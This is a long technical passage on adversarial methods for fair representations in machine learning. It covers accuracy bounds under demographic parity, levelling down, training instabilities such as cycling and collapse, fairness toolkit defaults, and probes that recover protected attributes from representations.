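Pouget and colleagues retested five newer methods on the Health data, using four of the same tasks. They did not include LAFTR, and they set the age cut-off at 60 instead of 70. They measured how often each new label agreed with the Charlson label, which was for 70% of patients with METAB3 and 50% with MSC2A3, a level they treat as unrelated. The five methods did reasonably well on METAB3. On weakly related tasks, some classifiers built on the supposedly fair representations had larger parity gaps than a classifier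 trained on the raw data.

LAFTR's results do not follow this pattern, at least for equalized odds. Its gap fell by 14% on METAB3, the most closely related of the four tasks, and by 22% on MSC2A3. This may be because LAFTR learned to reconstruct the records, while the five methods used the Charlson label as their measure of usefulness. But when Pouget and colleagues replaced the label with reconstruction in three of the methods, one improved clearly on weakly related tasks and got worse on closely related ones. The other two improved slightly on some tasks but were still poor on MSC2A3.

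### What Z still reveals about age

The last column of the table shows that LAFTR did not remove all information about age from Z. Always guessing the larger age group would be right about 74% of the time, and the new network was right 76.1% of the time. Accuracy was about 78.5% with the other encoders, so LAFTR removed roughly half of the advantage over guessing.

Accuracy understates the leak when the groups are unequal. With 26% of patients in the smaller group, an accuracy of 0.761 implies a test discrepancy of at least 0.08, but it could be much larger. If the network wrongly placed 10% of the larger group in the smaller one, it would have to identify about 37% of the smaller group correctly to reach the same accuracy, and the discrepancy would be about 0.27. The paper does not give the two error rates, so the true figure is unknown. Madras and colleagues normalized the adversary's loss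 by group because of this problem, but their own test still has it.

Some of the leak may be legitimate. Equalized odds allows Z to reveal age to the extent that the Charlson label does, and older patients tend to have more illnesses. A network can use this connection to predict age from Z even if the encoder meets the criterion perfectly. Comparing a network that receives both Z and the Charlson label with one that receives only the label would separate this permitted leak from any that equalized odds forbids, but the paper does not include this comparison.

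The encoder in all these tests also took A as an input, so the owner has to know the age group of every new patient, as with the model in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. LAFTR can run without A as an input, but the paper does not include results for that version. On Adult, *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* found that its encoder gave similar parity gaps with and without sex as an input. Including sex helped to hide it only when the representation had to stay very accurate for predicting income.

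The owner has to choose the protected attribute before training, too, and a representation that hides age may still reveal sex. Creager describes a successor to LAFTR that learns from labels for several attributes and stores each attribute in its own part of the representation, so that anyone can delete the relevant parts later. On synthetic images in which an object's shape was correlated with its position, deleting the part for shape removed almost all of the parity gap in predicting position, with very little loss of accuracy. The comparison models reduced the gap by at most about 0.05. Results on photographs of celebrities were mixed, and for some subgroups no setting of the method that was tried gave a small gap. An owner who does not trust the users would have to delete the parts before sharing the representation, and so would again need to know which groups to protect.

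## What fairness costs in accuracy

When base rates differ between groups, group membership A carries information about the label, so an encoder that hides A also has to hide some of what the predictor needs. Zhao and Gordon proved a lower bound on the resulting error for every method that reaches demographic parity, with or without an adversary.

### The lower bound

Write b₀ and b₁ for the two groups' base rates, and e₀ and e₁ for their error rates, the shares of each group for whom Ŷ differs from Y. If Ŷ satisfies demographic parity, then

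e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

To see why, suppose the bank approves the same share r of each group. In the first group, the number of approvals can differ from the number of repayers only if the bank makes mistakes, and each mistake changes the difference by at most one person. So |r − b₀| ≤ e₀, and in the same way |r − b₁| ≤ e₁. The direct distance from b₀ to b₁ is no longer than the route through r, which gives

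|b₀ − b₁| ≤ |b₀ − r| + |r − b₁| ≤ e₀ + e₁.

In the loan example the base rates are 0.40 and 0.20, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.20. The bank that approved 30 people per group refused 10 repayers in the first group and lent to 10 defaulters in the second, so its error rates were 0.10 and 0.10, which meets the bound exactly. The bank would also meet it by approving only repayers, 20 from each group, with error rates of 0.20 and 0, or by approving 40 from each, including every repayer, with error rates of 0 and 0.20. The bound therefore sets the minimum total but not how it is divided between the groups.

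At least one group must have an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more. Overall accuracy can hide this, because the bound weights both groups equally whatever their size. Suppose the first group is nine times as large as the second. A bank with perfect foresight that approves 40% of each group misjudges only 2% of all applicants, but all of them are in the smaller group, where the error rate is 20%.

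The 2022 journal version of Zhao and Gordon constructs a randomized classifier that satisfies parity with the fewest possible errors, starting from the best unconstrained classifier for each group. It also uses a linear program to compute the bound for more than two groups. According to *Fair and Optimal Classification via Postprocessing*, that version assumes noiseless data, in which the best unconstrained classifier makes no mistakes. For noisy data, such as real lending data, the later paper gives the exact minimum error under parity as the solution to a barycenter problem, which means finding the single distribution closest to those of all the groups.

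### Approximate parity and imperfect representations

Few trained models reach exact parity. If the bank approves shares r₀ and r₁ instead of a common r, the route from b₀ to b₁ has an extra leg from r₀ to r₁, whose length is the parity gap. Hence

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − parity gap.

A bank that approves 35 of the first group and 25 of the second has a parity gap of 0.10. Even with perfect foresight, it makes five mistakes in each group, so the two error rates add up to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, which is again the minimum.

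The version for representations follows because no classifier on Z can have a parity gap larger than d, the total variation distance between the two groups' representations:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − d.

This limits honest users as well as hostile ones. In the loan example, if an owner reduces d to 0.05, every lender who relies on Z alone has error rates that add up to at least 0.15. The bound applies separately to each label a user might predict. For the savings bank, whose customers keep their accounts open equally often in both groups, the bound is zero. An owner who doesn't know which labels users will predict can't know how much accuracy those users will lose by relying on the representation.

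Zhao and Gordon also prove versions based on the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances, two other measures of how far apart distributions are. The Jensen-Shannon version suits an adversary trained with log-loss, because with balanced groups that adversary's best loss determines the Jensen-Shannon distance. But both versions are much weaker. For a fully invariant representation in the loan example, their lower bounds on the sum of the error rates are below 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the total variation version.

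### What happened on Adult

Zhao and Gordon then trained a network with three hidden layers on the Adult dataset, with and without an adversary that took its last hidden layer as input. They changed only the weight on the adversary's loss.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference between them | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
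| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

Raising the weight to 5 cut the parity gap by five sixths and increased overall error by less than one percentage point. Raising it to 50 cut the gap by only another 0.004 and added another 3.5 points of error. The sums and differences in the table imply error rates at that weight of about 23.6% for men and 12.4% for women. Only 11.3% of women in Adult are high earners, so a rule that predicted a low income for every woman would have been more accurate for women than this model.

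Errors rose as the gap closed, as Zhao and Gordon expected, but this is weak support for the theorem. The base rates differ by 0.197, and the ordinary network's error rates already added up to 0.275, so under the theorem a model could have reached perfect parity without additional errors. The rise to 0.360 must have other causes, such as noise in the data, which the theorem doesn't account for, or a large adversary weight that interferes with training.

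They also write that the difference between the groups' error rates gradually decreased. The table hardly supports this, since the difference fell from 0.115 to 0.106 and then rose to 0.112, and the table gives no measure of variation between runs.

### When invariant representations equalize errors

They expected the difference to shrink because of a second theorem, about accuracy parity, the criterion that both groups have the same error rate. Applied to a representation, it limits the difference as follows:

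|e₀ − e₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + d + m.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the noise in each group, meaning the error rate of the best possible rule for that group, and d is again the total variation distance. The term m is how often the two groups' best rules disagree, measured in the group where they disagree less. Adversarial training reduces only d. If the labels contain no noise and the same rule is best for both groups, a fully invariant representation guarantees equal error rates.

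The condition on m is a real restriction. Suppose Z is a single binary digit that equals 1 for half of each group. In the first group, only the people with a 1 repay, and in the second, only the people with a 0 do. Z is independent of group, but any rule based only on Z that is right about everyone in one group is wrong about everyone in the other.

Different base rates make the guarantee weak even in milder cases. The base rate b₀ differs by at most n₀ from the share of people that group 0's best rule approves, and b₁ differs by at most n₁ from the share for group 1. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, those two shares differ by at most m, so |b₀ − b₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + m. For an invariant representation, the theorem's upper bound on the difference in error rates is therefore at least the difference in base rates. On Adult that bound is at least 0.197, and the ordinary network's error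 rates differed by only 0.115, so the theorem was no reason to expect the error rates to converge in this experiment.

### Aligning representations within each label

Zhao and Gordon suggested that future methods might reweight the training data so that the base rates match. The sample with four equal cells showed that this moves the target from parity towards equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, by Zhao and colleagues, targets equalized odds directly. Its two adversaries make the encoder hide the group only within each label, so the representations of repayers and defaulters can still differ.

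This avoids the lower bound. The parity gap may now be as large as the difference in base rates, so the minimum on the errors drops to zero, and a perfect predictor is allowed. A zero minimum doesn't ensure that errors will be small, however, so the method also changes the predictor's loss to the balanced error rate, which Zhao and colleagues define as

BER = false positive rate + false negative rate.

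Ordinary accuracy weights every person equally, so on Adult, where about a quarter of people are high earners, a model can do badly on high earners and still have fairly high accuracy. The balanced error rate gives the two labels equal weight. Gradient descent can't minimize it directly, so the method uses log-loss and weights each person by the inverse frequency of their label. On Adult, a high earner then counts about three times as much as a low earner.

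If the representations align perfectly within each label, every classifier on Z has error rates that add up to at most 2 × BER. For any classifier at all,

|e₀ − e₁| ≤ |b₀ − b₁| × BER + 2 × (equalized odds gap),

where the equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in true positive and false positive rates. When equalized odds holds exactly, Zhao and colleagues also give the difference itself:

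|e₀ − e₁| = |b₀ − b₁| × |false positive rate − false negative rate|.

The bank that approved 36 and 23 people had a false positive rate of 0.10 and a false negative rate of 0.25 in both groups. It was wrong about 16 people in the first group and 13 in the second. The difference in overall error rate, 0.03, is the difference in base rates (0.20) times the gap between the false negative and false positive rates (0.15). If both rates had been 0.15, the bank would have been wrong about 15 people in each group. Equalized odds and equal error rates are therefore compatible even when the base rates differ and the predictor makes mistakes. Minimizing the balanced error removes the main reason for a model to have one of the two rates far above the other, though it does not force them to be equal.

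Zhao and colleagues compared their method with LAFTR, an adversary for parity like Edwards and Storkey's, an ordinary network, and a variant of their own method that kept the ordinary prediction loss. On Adult, the difference in error rates between groups was around 0.12 for every model except the full method, which brought it almost to zero at an adversary weight of 1,000. LAFTR and both versions of their method reached a small equalized odds gap, and the adversary for parity did best on the parity gap. The variant reduced the equalized odds gap more than LAFTR did. Zhao and colleagues credit its two separate adversaries and its use of log-loss instead of absolute error, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

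Equalizing errors on Adult raised the full method's total error considerably. Going by Zhao and Gordon's table, an ordinary network misclassifies roughly 19.5% of men and 8% of women. A fairness term is unlikely to bring the men's error rate down to 8%, so the two rates must have converged mostly because the model made more mistakes about women. Many of these mistakes probably favoured the women, since the balanced loss makes a model predict high incomes more often.

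The method did better on the COMPAS data, which has 4,320 defendants for training and 1,852 for testing. Overall, 46.7% of the defendants reoffended, including 40.0% of white defendants and 52.9% of Black defendants. All the fair methods lost accuracy as the adversary's weight rose, but the full conditional method lost the least. Balancing the loss changed little because the labels were already nearly balanced.

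### Errors measured on biased data

These accuracy losses are all measured against the recorded labels, so if the records are wrong, some of the counted errors are correct decisions. Suppose that 30 people in each group of the loan example would repay, but a lender wrongly recorded 10 defaulters in the first group as repayers and pursued the second group so aggressively that it recorded 10 reliable borrowers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 0.40 and 0.20, and the two groups' error rates under any parity classifier sum to at least 0.20 when measured against the records. Yet a bank that approved the 30 true repayers in each group would have made no mistakes. This is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theorem, because the true base rates are equal and the bound for the true labels is zero.

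*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument about biased inputs. It assumes that the labels are correct but that one group's features are noisier, because of unequal opportunity or poor measurement, which makes it harder to separate that group's qualified members from its unqualified ones. The fairness criterion is equal opportunity, and for simplicity the paper assumes that half of each group is qualified.

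In their example, exam scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4, so the most accurate cut-off is 2. In the other group the averages are 1 and 4, so the most accurate cut-off is 2.5. At these cut-offs, 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the other. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 makes these failure rates equal but raises the second group's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%, because more unqualified people pass.

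Dutta and colleagues prove that a second, "ideal" dataset always exists on which the fair cut-off is also the most accurate. In this example, their construction lowers the average score of unqualified people in the second group from 1 to 0, which makes the two groups' scores identical and a cut-off of 2 best for both. A model can therefore lose accuracy on the recorded data but none on the ideal data, and they conclude that developers should judge accuracy on the ideal data.

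Dutta and colleagues' existence proof doesn't show that the recorded data are biased, since it produces ideal data for every dataset in their setting where one group is harder to separate, whether or not anything unjust happened. They acknowledge that the ideal data are not unique and propose choosing the version closest to the recorded data. That rule is sensible, but it provides no evidence that the world would look that way without discrimination. Such evidence requires knowing how the records came about. Without it, a bank could excuse any loss of accuracy by assuming its records are biased.

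Their other suggestion, collecting an additional feature, is easier to act on. It makes the groups easier to separate if and only if the new feature carries information about the label that the existing features lack. In the example, they add a second test on which the second group's unqualified people average 1 and its qualified people 2. By the same arithmetic, the error at which that group matches the privileged group's 2.3% of missed people falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. Applicants have to take another test, but Dutta and colleagues answer that people who apply for a job or a loan often want the chance to provide more information, and that an institution can ask everybody for it.

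### Who bears the cost

Even with perfect records, a sum of error rates doesn't show how the errors affect people. In the loan example, approving 20 people per group and approving 40 per group both meet Zhao and Gordon's bound exactly. The first policy refuses 20 people who would repay and leaves the second group with the same 20 loans it would have had anyway. The second policy approves everyone who would repay, but also lends to 20 people who will default.

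Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe the first policy as levelling down: it achieves equality by making a group worse off while helping nobody. They argue that much of fair machine learning does this by default. Parity requires only that the rates match, so the developer picks the most accurate model that complies, and changing the decisions about which the model is least sure adds the fewest expected errors. Suppose a bank needs to close a gap of two approvals. Refusing a person in the first group with a 52% chance of repaying and approving one in the second group with a 48% chance each add 0.04 expected errors, for a total of 0.08. Approving two people from the second group instead, with chances of 48% and 44%, adds 0.16. The most accurate option therefore takes an approval from the first group, although the bank could have closed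 the gap by only adding approvals in the second.

The same reasoning applies to adversarial training. The adversary's loss falls when the groups differ and rises when they are alike, whether training makes them alike by raising one group or lowering the other. The prediction loss, which rewards accuracy, determines which of these happens.

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Developers can narrow the gap by flagging more Black patients as high risk, until the false alarms become unacceptable. They can close any remaining gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient. The harm is clear because a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another. Loans are a harder case because a bank may have a fixed sum to lend, so refusing one applicant can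 free money for another. But a classifier usually has no information about such limits, as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, so this justification has to come from outside the model.

To see how common the pattern is, they ran standard example code from two fairness toolkits. On Adult, Fairlearn improved the disadvantaged group's rate and worsened the other group's, whether it enforced parity, equal true positive rates or equal true negative rates. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 did the same on German credit data. These were not adversarial methods, and the results alone don't establish that the losses were avoidable. They do show why a single gap is a poor way to report fairness, since a gap of zero doesn't show which group's rate changed. Zhang and colleagues' counts of the favourable predictions that men lost and women gained on Adult are more informative.

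As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a minimum approval rate or true positive rate. Lowering a group's rate never helps to meet such a constraint. They applied one to Adult by adjusting each group's cut-off after training. The women's approval rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. Accuracy fell more than under parity, as the bank example would suggest. They plotted these results on training data because the test results were noisier. Their adjustment, like Hardt and colleagues', requires knowing every new applicant's group.

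Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified. In response to a lawsuit that sought to block the extension of marriage to same-sex couples, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the validity of the state's marriage law was settled, and gay and lesbian people saw this as support. A developer could similarly hold back performance for the favoured group to force improvements for the other. But these are deliberate, temporary decisions with a stated purpose, whereas an optimizer levels down without anyone deciding that it should.

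*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a compromise that would equalize the groups' expected benefits only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness rule. In the loan example, if each approval counts as a benefit, the first group would keep its 40 approvals and the second would rise to 40. This would hurt the lender and perhaps also the 20 borrowers who default.

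Much technical work keeps accuracy as the objective. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, develops methods that minimize classification error under a chosen group constraint. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to the objective itself, so better optimization does not answer them. A method that finds the most accurate fair classifier will level down whenever that is the most accurate way to satisfy the constraint.

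A field test of a deployed system found the same pattern. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts its bids for housing ads so that the mix of people who see an ad matches the mix of people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system applied to one ad in each pair. In all 18 tests by race, the mismatch between the two mixes was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the ads with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups saw the ad less often with the system.

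The two ads in each pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference. Still, Imana and colleagues found that splitting the ad's budget between the groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. At least part of the loss therefore came from how Meta chose to meet the requirement.

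## When training goes wrong

Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to a model that has reached parity, but adversarial training can fail long before that point. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method is "often touchy" and that wrong settings make it diverge quickly. According to *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025), instability and a lack of formal guarantees are still the main limits of adversarial methods.

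During training, a developer can watch each network's loss and each group's rate of favourable predictions. The main failures look different in that record:

| Failure | Adversary's loss | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary too strong | Close to 0 | Parity gap about as large as without an adversary |
| Adversary too weak | At chance level | Parity gap stays large |
| Cycling | Rises and falls repeatedly | The favoured group keeps changing |
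| Collapse | At chance level | Everybody gets the same prediction |
| Drift from equalized odds to parity | No clear sign | Parity gap keeps shrinking while true positive rates move apart |

Chance level is the log-loss of guessing from the group sizes alone, which is 0.69 for equal groups and about 0.63 on Adult. Successful training also ends at this loss, so the adversary's loss can't confirm success unless the predictions are checked too. Plotting the signed difference between the groups' rates also helps, because the absolute gap reaches zero whenever the favoured group changes, so a cycling model can look fair at a single check.

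### An adversary that is too strong or too weak

Edwards and Storkey consider the balance between the encoder and the adversary the key issue in training. If the adversary is too competent, the encoder gets weak gradients, and if it is not competent enough, the gradients are uninformative.

Both problems appear in the earlier example in which Z is a single number. With a weight of 2, the adversary assigned a probability of 0.73 to the correct group for an applicant with A = 1 and Z = 0.5, and the slope that moved the encoder was 0.54. If the same applicant had Z = 2.3, the probability would be 0.99 and the slope only 0.02. The encoder would move 27 times more slowly, even though Z would reveal more about the group.

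If the adversary has learned the wrong sign, its weight is −2. At Z = 0.5 it gives the correct group a probability of 0.27, and the slope is −1.46. The encoder raises Z and pushes the groups apart almost three times as fast as it pulled them together against the competent adversary. Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, calls this signal paradoxical because the encoder makes large updates when the adversary is unreliable and small ones when it is reliable.

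Developers of generative networks partly address weak gradients by training the generator to raise the probability of the wrong answer instead of lowering the probability of the right one. In the example, this would make the slope at Z = 2.3 equal to 1.98. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that this version has the same stationary points, although the two networks no longer optimize exact opposites. The change does not correct an adversary with the wrong sign.

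### Losses that cycle

Training may never converge, even when the two networks are well matched. The simplest example is a game in which one player chooses a number θ to minimize θ × φ, and the other chooses φ to maximize it. Here θ could be the difference between the groups' average Z, and φ the adversary's weight. When both are small and the groups are equal in size, the adversary's log-loss improves on chance by about θφ/4, so the product is a reasonable approximation.

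The game's solution is (0, 0), where the groups coincide and the adversary ignores Z. The derivative of the product is φ for the first player and θ for the second. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates are

θ ← θ − 0.1φ and φ ← φ + 0.1θ,

both computed from the old values. Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). The cross terms cancel when the new values are squared and added, so each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by exactly 1.01. After 100 steps the distance is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64 times where it started, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times. The path circles the solution roughly once every 63 steps, and the groups swap order twice per circle.

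Alternating updates are the same except that the second player uses the new θ. The quantity θ² + φ² − 0.1θφ then stays at exactly 1, so the players' distance from the solution stays between 0.976 and 1.026 forever, and they neither diverge nor reach it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that in games of this type, simultaneous updates diverge at any step size, while alternating updates stay bounded if the step size is below a limit, which is 2 here.

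This is a reason to prefer Edwards and Storkey's alternation to a plain gradient reversal layer, which updates both networks from the same pass. The danger is smaller with real data than in the game, because people in the same group have different values of Z. An adversary with a large weight therefore makes confident mistakes, and its log-loss pushes the weight back towards zero, which damps the cycle.

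Gidel and colleagues discuss two methods from older optimization research. The first averages all the positions visited. This works for alternating updates, whose average approaches (0, 0), but not for simultaneous updates, whose average also diverges. The second, extrapolation, computes the gradients at the point where the next step would land, then applies them from the current point. In the product game with a step of 0.1, this reduces the distance from (0, 0) to 0.61 after 100 steps. Extrapolation needs two gradient computations per update, though a variant needs only one because it reuses the previous gradient. On image generation, these techniques improved standard quality scores by 4–6%.

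Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, extended the case for alternating updates to games that limit the players' choices. They proved that if the solution lies inside those limits, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T alternating steps. Their numerical results suggest that with simultaneous updates the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. Neither result covers neural networks, whose losses are not simple products.

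### Keeping the two networks in balance

Edwards and Storkey considered pausing whichever network is ahead. The adversary skips its update when its accuracy is above, say, 90%, and the encoder skips its update when that accuracy is below 60%. They report that this "sometimes improves results" but give no figures. These thresholds suit groups of similar size. On Adult, an adversary that always predicts "man" is 67% accurate, so the encoder would keep updating against an adversary that has learned nothing. If one group made up 95% of the data, the adversary would pass 90% by always predicting that group and would then stop updating. Averaging the accuracy over the two groups would fix both problems.

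Developers can also strengthen the adversary by giving it several steps for each encoder step, as Schmidhuber did, or by raising its learning rate. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), the adversary's learning rate is five times the encoder's. The *adversarial_bias_mitigator* in AllenNLP, a toolkit for language models, comes with similar advice, which is to lower both step sizes, start the adversary's parameters small and raise its learning rate.

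Knobbout objects that training the adversary fully before every encoder step is slow and risks making it too strong. That risk is greatest early in training, before the groups overlap, because after that no adversary can be confident about most people. None of these works compares different numbers of adversary steps with everything else held fixed, so the argument for extra steps rests mainly on the theory, which assumes the best possible adversary.

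Knobbout's own remedy, dampening, replaces the pauses with a sliding scale. For each batch, it computes

d = max(0, adversary's accuracy − g) / (1 − g),

where g is the share of the larger group in the batch. If 80 of 128 people are men, g is 0.625, and an adversary with 70% accuracy has d = 0.2. The encoder's adversarial term shrinks as d approaches 0, and the adversary's own updates shrink as d approaches 1, so whichever side is behind has time to catch up.

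Knobbout combines this with stacking, an idea from earlier work. After training one encoder, the developer freezes it, trains another on its output, and repeats until a newly trained adversary's accuracy falls below a chosen limit. Later encoders can't restore information that an earlier one removed. A limit such as "no more than 60% accuracy at guessing sex" is also easier to justify to a bank's managers than a weight of 0.3.

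Knobbout tested the method on two datasets, hiding whether a film review was positive in one and whether a handwritten digit was an 8 in the other. The table shows how accurately a new neural network recovered the hidden attribute from the finished representation, as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | Film reviews | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.81 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
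| ALFR | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
| Dampening, one encoder | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Dampening, three encoders | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.02 |
| Always guessing the larger class | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On the reviews, dampening alone cut the variation between runs by two thirds, which is good evidence that it stabilizes training. On the digits, it hid less of the sensitive attribute than ALFR did until Knobbout added more encoders. Each extra encoder also made reconstruction worse, though it stayed better than ALFR's. The experiments had no label to predict, so they don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using the method.

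Dampening can also fail when groups differ greatly in size. In Madras and colleagues' example, where one group is 5% of the population, the most accurate adversary predicts the larger group for everyone. Its d is 0, so the encoder gets no signal, even though a classifier using Z could have a parity gap of 0.37. Batches with equal numbers from each group would avoid this.

### Changing the weight during training

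According to *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), if the weight on the adversary's loss is too low, the model simply minimizes its prediction error. Knobbout warns that too high a weight can produce a constant representation. On Adult, this collapse would give a prediction loss of about 0.55, the log-loss of predicting the same probability of high income for everyone.

Zhang and colleagues used a changing weight to stop their equalized odds model from drifting towards parity. A developer can detect that drift by comparing the measured parity gap with the gap that equalized odds implies. The earlier formula gives an implied gap of 9.4 points for their final model, so a measured gap of 3 points would have been a warning.

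Zhang and colleagues set the adversary's weight to √t at step t and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. Between step 100 and step 10,000, the weight rises from 10 to 100 while the step size falls a hundredfold. Fairness therefore counts for more and more relative to accuracy, but the product of the weight and the step size still shrinks towards zero, which is meant to prevent divergence. More than half of the total step size over 10,000 steps falls in the first 100, so a bad start is hard to correct. Zhang and colleagues say the schedule made it much easier for the predictor to fool the adversary, but they give no results without it. In Celis and Keswani's related method, changing the weight's schedule made little difference.

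Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, adjust the weight in response to the measured unfairness. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn a smooth curve for each connection instead of a single weight. After each pass through the data, the method divides the lower group's rate of favourable predictions by the higher group's to get a ratio p, and updates the adversary's weight λ with

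λ ← λ + 0.04 × (target − p) / target,

keeping λ between 0.1 and 1. With a target of 0.9 and a ratio of 0.3, λ rises by about 0.027. It falls again once the ratio passes the target.

They tested this on applications to the computer science department at the University of California, Irvine, with low income and first-generation status as the protected attributes. On the larger dataset, of 26,243 applications, their models were 81.7–82.5% accurate, compared with 74.9–78.6% for ordinary networks trained against an adversary. But the ordinary networks had parity gaps of at most 0.015, compared with 0.026–0.043 for their models. Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives one model a ratio of 99.25%, which allows a parity gap of at most 0.0075, but reports a gap of 0.026 for the same model.

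Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague credit the adaptive weight for much of their result, but they never tested it separately from the new type of network, and their training losses still spiked. Adapting the weight is a sensible way to reduce tuning, but their results are weak evidence that it stabilizes training.

### Choosing a model fairly

Any schedule still requires comparing several models, usually by training with a range of adversary weights. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 and holds the other weight fixed. Including 0 shows what the model does without an adversary.

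Each weight needs several runs with different random seeds, which change the starting parameters and the order of the data. In the reruns of adversarial debiasing on Adult, the gap in error rates averaged 14.2 points with a standard deviation of 8.6. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten runs would have a gap of about one point. A bank may deploy that run if its gap holds up on new data, but presenting it as the method's typical result would be misleading.

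The developer should therefore choose the weight, the seed and the stopping point on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. Edwards and Storkey followed this procedure in their comparison with LFR. They advise practitioners to search directly for the best model at the trade-off they care about. Anyone comparing methods should still report accuracy, the gap and its spread at every weight. The averages should include collapsed runs, since leaving them out hides the instability.

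### What AIF360 and Fairlearn do

Two widely used toolkits implement Zhang and colleagues' method, but with different defaults. AIF360, IBM's AI Fairness 360, defaults to a fixed adversary weight of 0.1 and 50 passes through the data. Release 0.2.3 updates both networks in a single call, with a slowly decaying learning rate. It prints both losses but has no validation check or early stopping. The documentation lists the same defaults and has no warning about instability.

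The fairness criterion in AIF360 is also easy to misread. The documentation describes predictions that carry no information about the group, which is demographic parity, but the adversary in the code also receives the true label, as it would for equalized odds. Its formula lacks the same label term as Zhang and colleagues' adversary, and the toolkit omits the rising weight they used to counter the drift towards parity. Users should measure the gaps for both criteria before assuming that the model meets either.

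Fairlearn lets users choose between the two criteria. By default, it aims for parity, with a weight of 1 and a single pass through the data. Its documentation warns of collapse, divergence and vanishing gradients, and recommends low or decaying learning rates, balanced losses, frequent validation and, for some tabular data, networks with one hidden layer. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Debiasing* guidance also warns of unstable training.

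Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* applies this advice to the Adult dataset. The weight rises with the square root of the step count, and the learning rate decays. Training stops at the first check where the parity gap is below 0.03, accuracy is above 80% and the share of positive predictions is between 1% and 99%. At the second check, the gap was 0.0000, but the model predicted a high income for only 5% of people, although about 24% have one. The model met all three conditions at the third check, with a gap of 0.0035, and training stopped after about half a pass through the data.

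On the test data, the gap was 0.033, outside the limit used to stop training. The model predicted a high income for 9% of people, and its accuracy of 80.6% implies that it found only about 28% of the actual high earners. A model can therefore pass the collapse check while missing most high earners, so the stopping rule should also require a minimum true positive rate.

The user guide's version of this example used the same networks, schedule and random seed but ended with the 12.7-point gap mentioned earlier, presumably because of small differences in the code or software version. The guide's version also runs its stopping check on the test data, so anyone who copies it should use a separate validation set instead.

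## Testing whether the protected attribute can still be recovered

An adversarially trained model can pass the checks described so far, with its adversary at chance level and a small parity gap in its predictions, and still produce a representation that reveals each person's group. The adversary is a single classifier with one architecture, trained while the encoder kept changing. To find out whether another company could recover the group from Z, the model's owner has to train new classifiers, called probes, on the finished representation.

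### New classifiers on the same tweets

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this with tweets. They trained encoders to predict either whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user, after deleting the emojis or user names that would have given the answer away. The protected attribute was the tweet author's race, gender or age. An earlier project had inferred race from the author's location and choice of words, and annotators had labeled gender and age by looking up 436 Twitter users. Each task label and each demographic group made up half of the data, so guessing was right 50% of the time.

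The adversary had one hidden layer and received the encoder's output through a gradient reversal layer. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a probe on its output, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets. The last column of the table shows the probe's accuracy converted into a test discrepancy.

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary in training | Probe accuracy after adversarial training | Test discrepancy after adversarial training |
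|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
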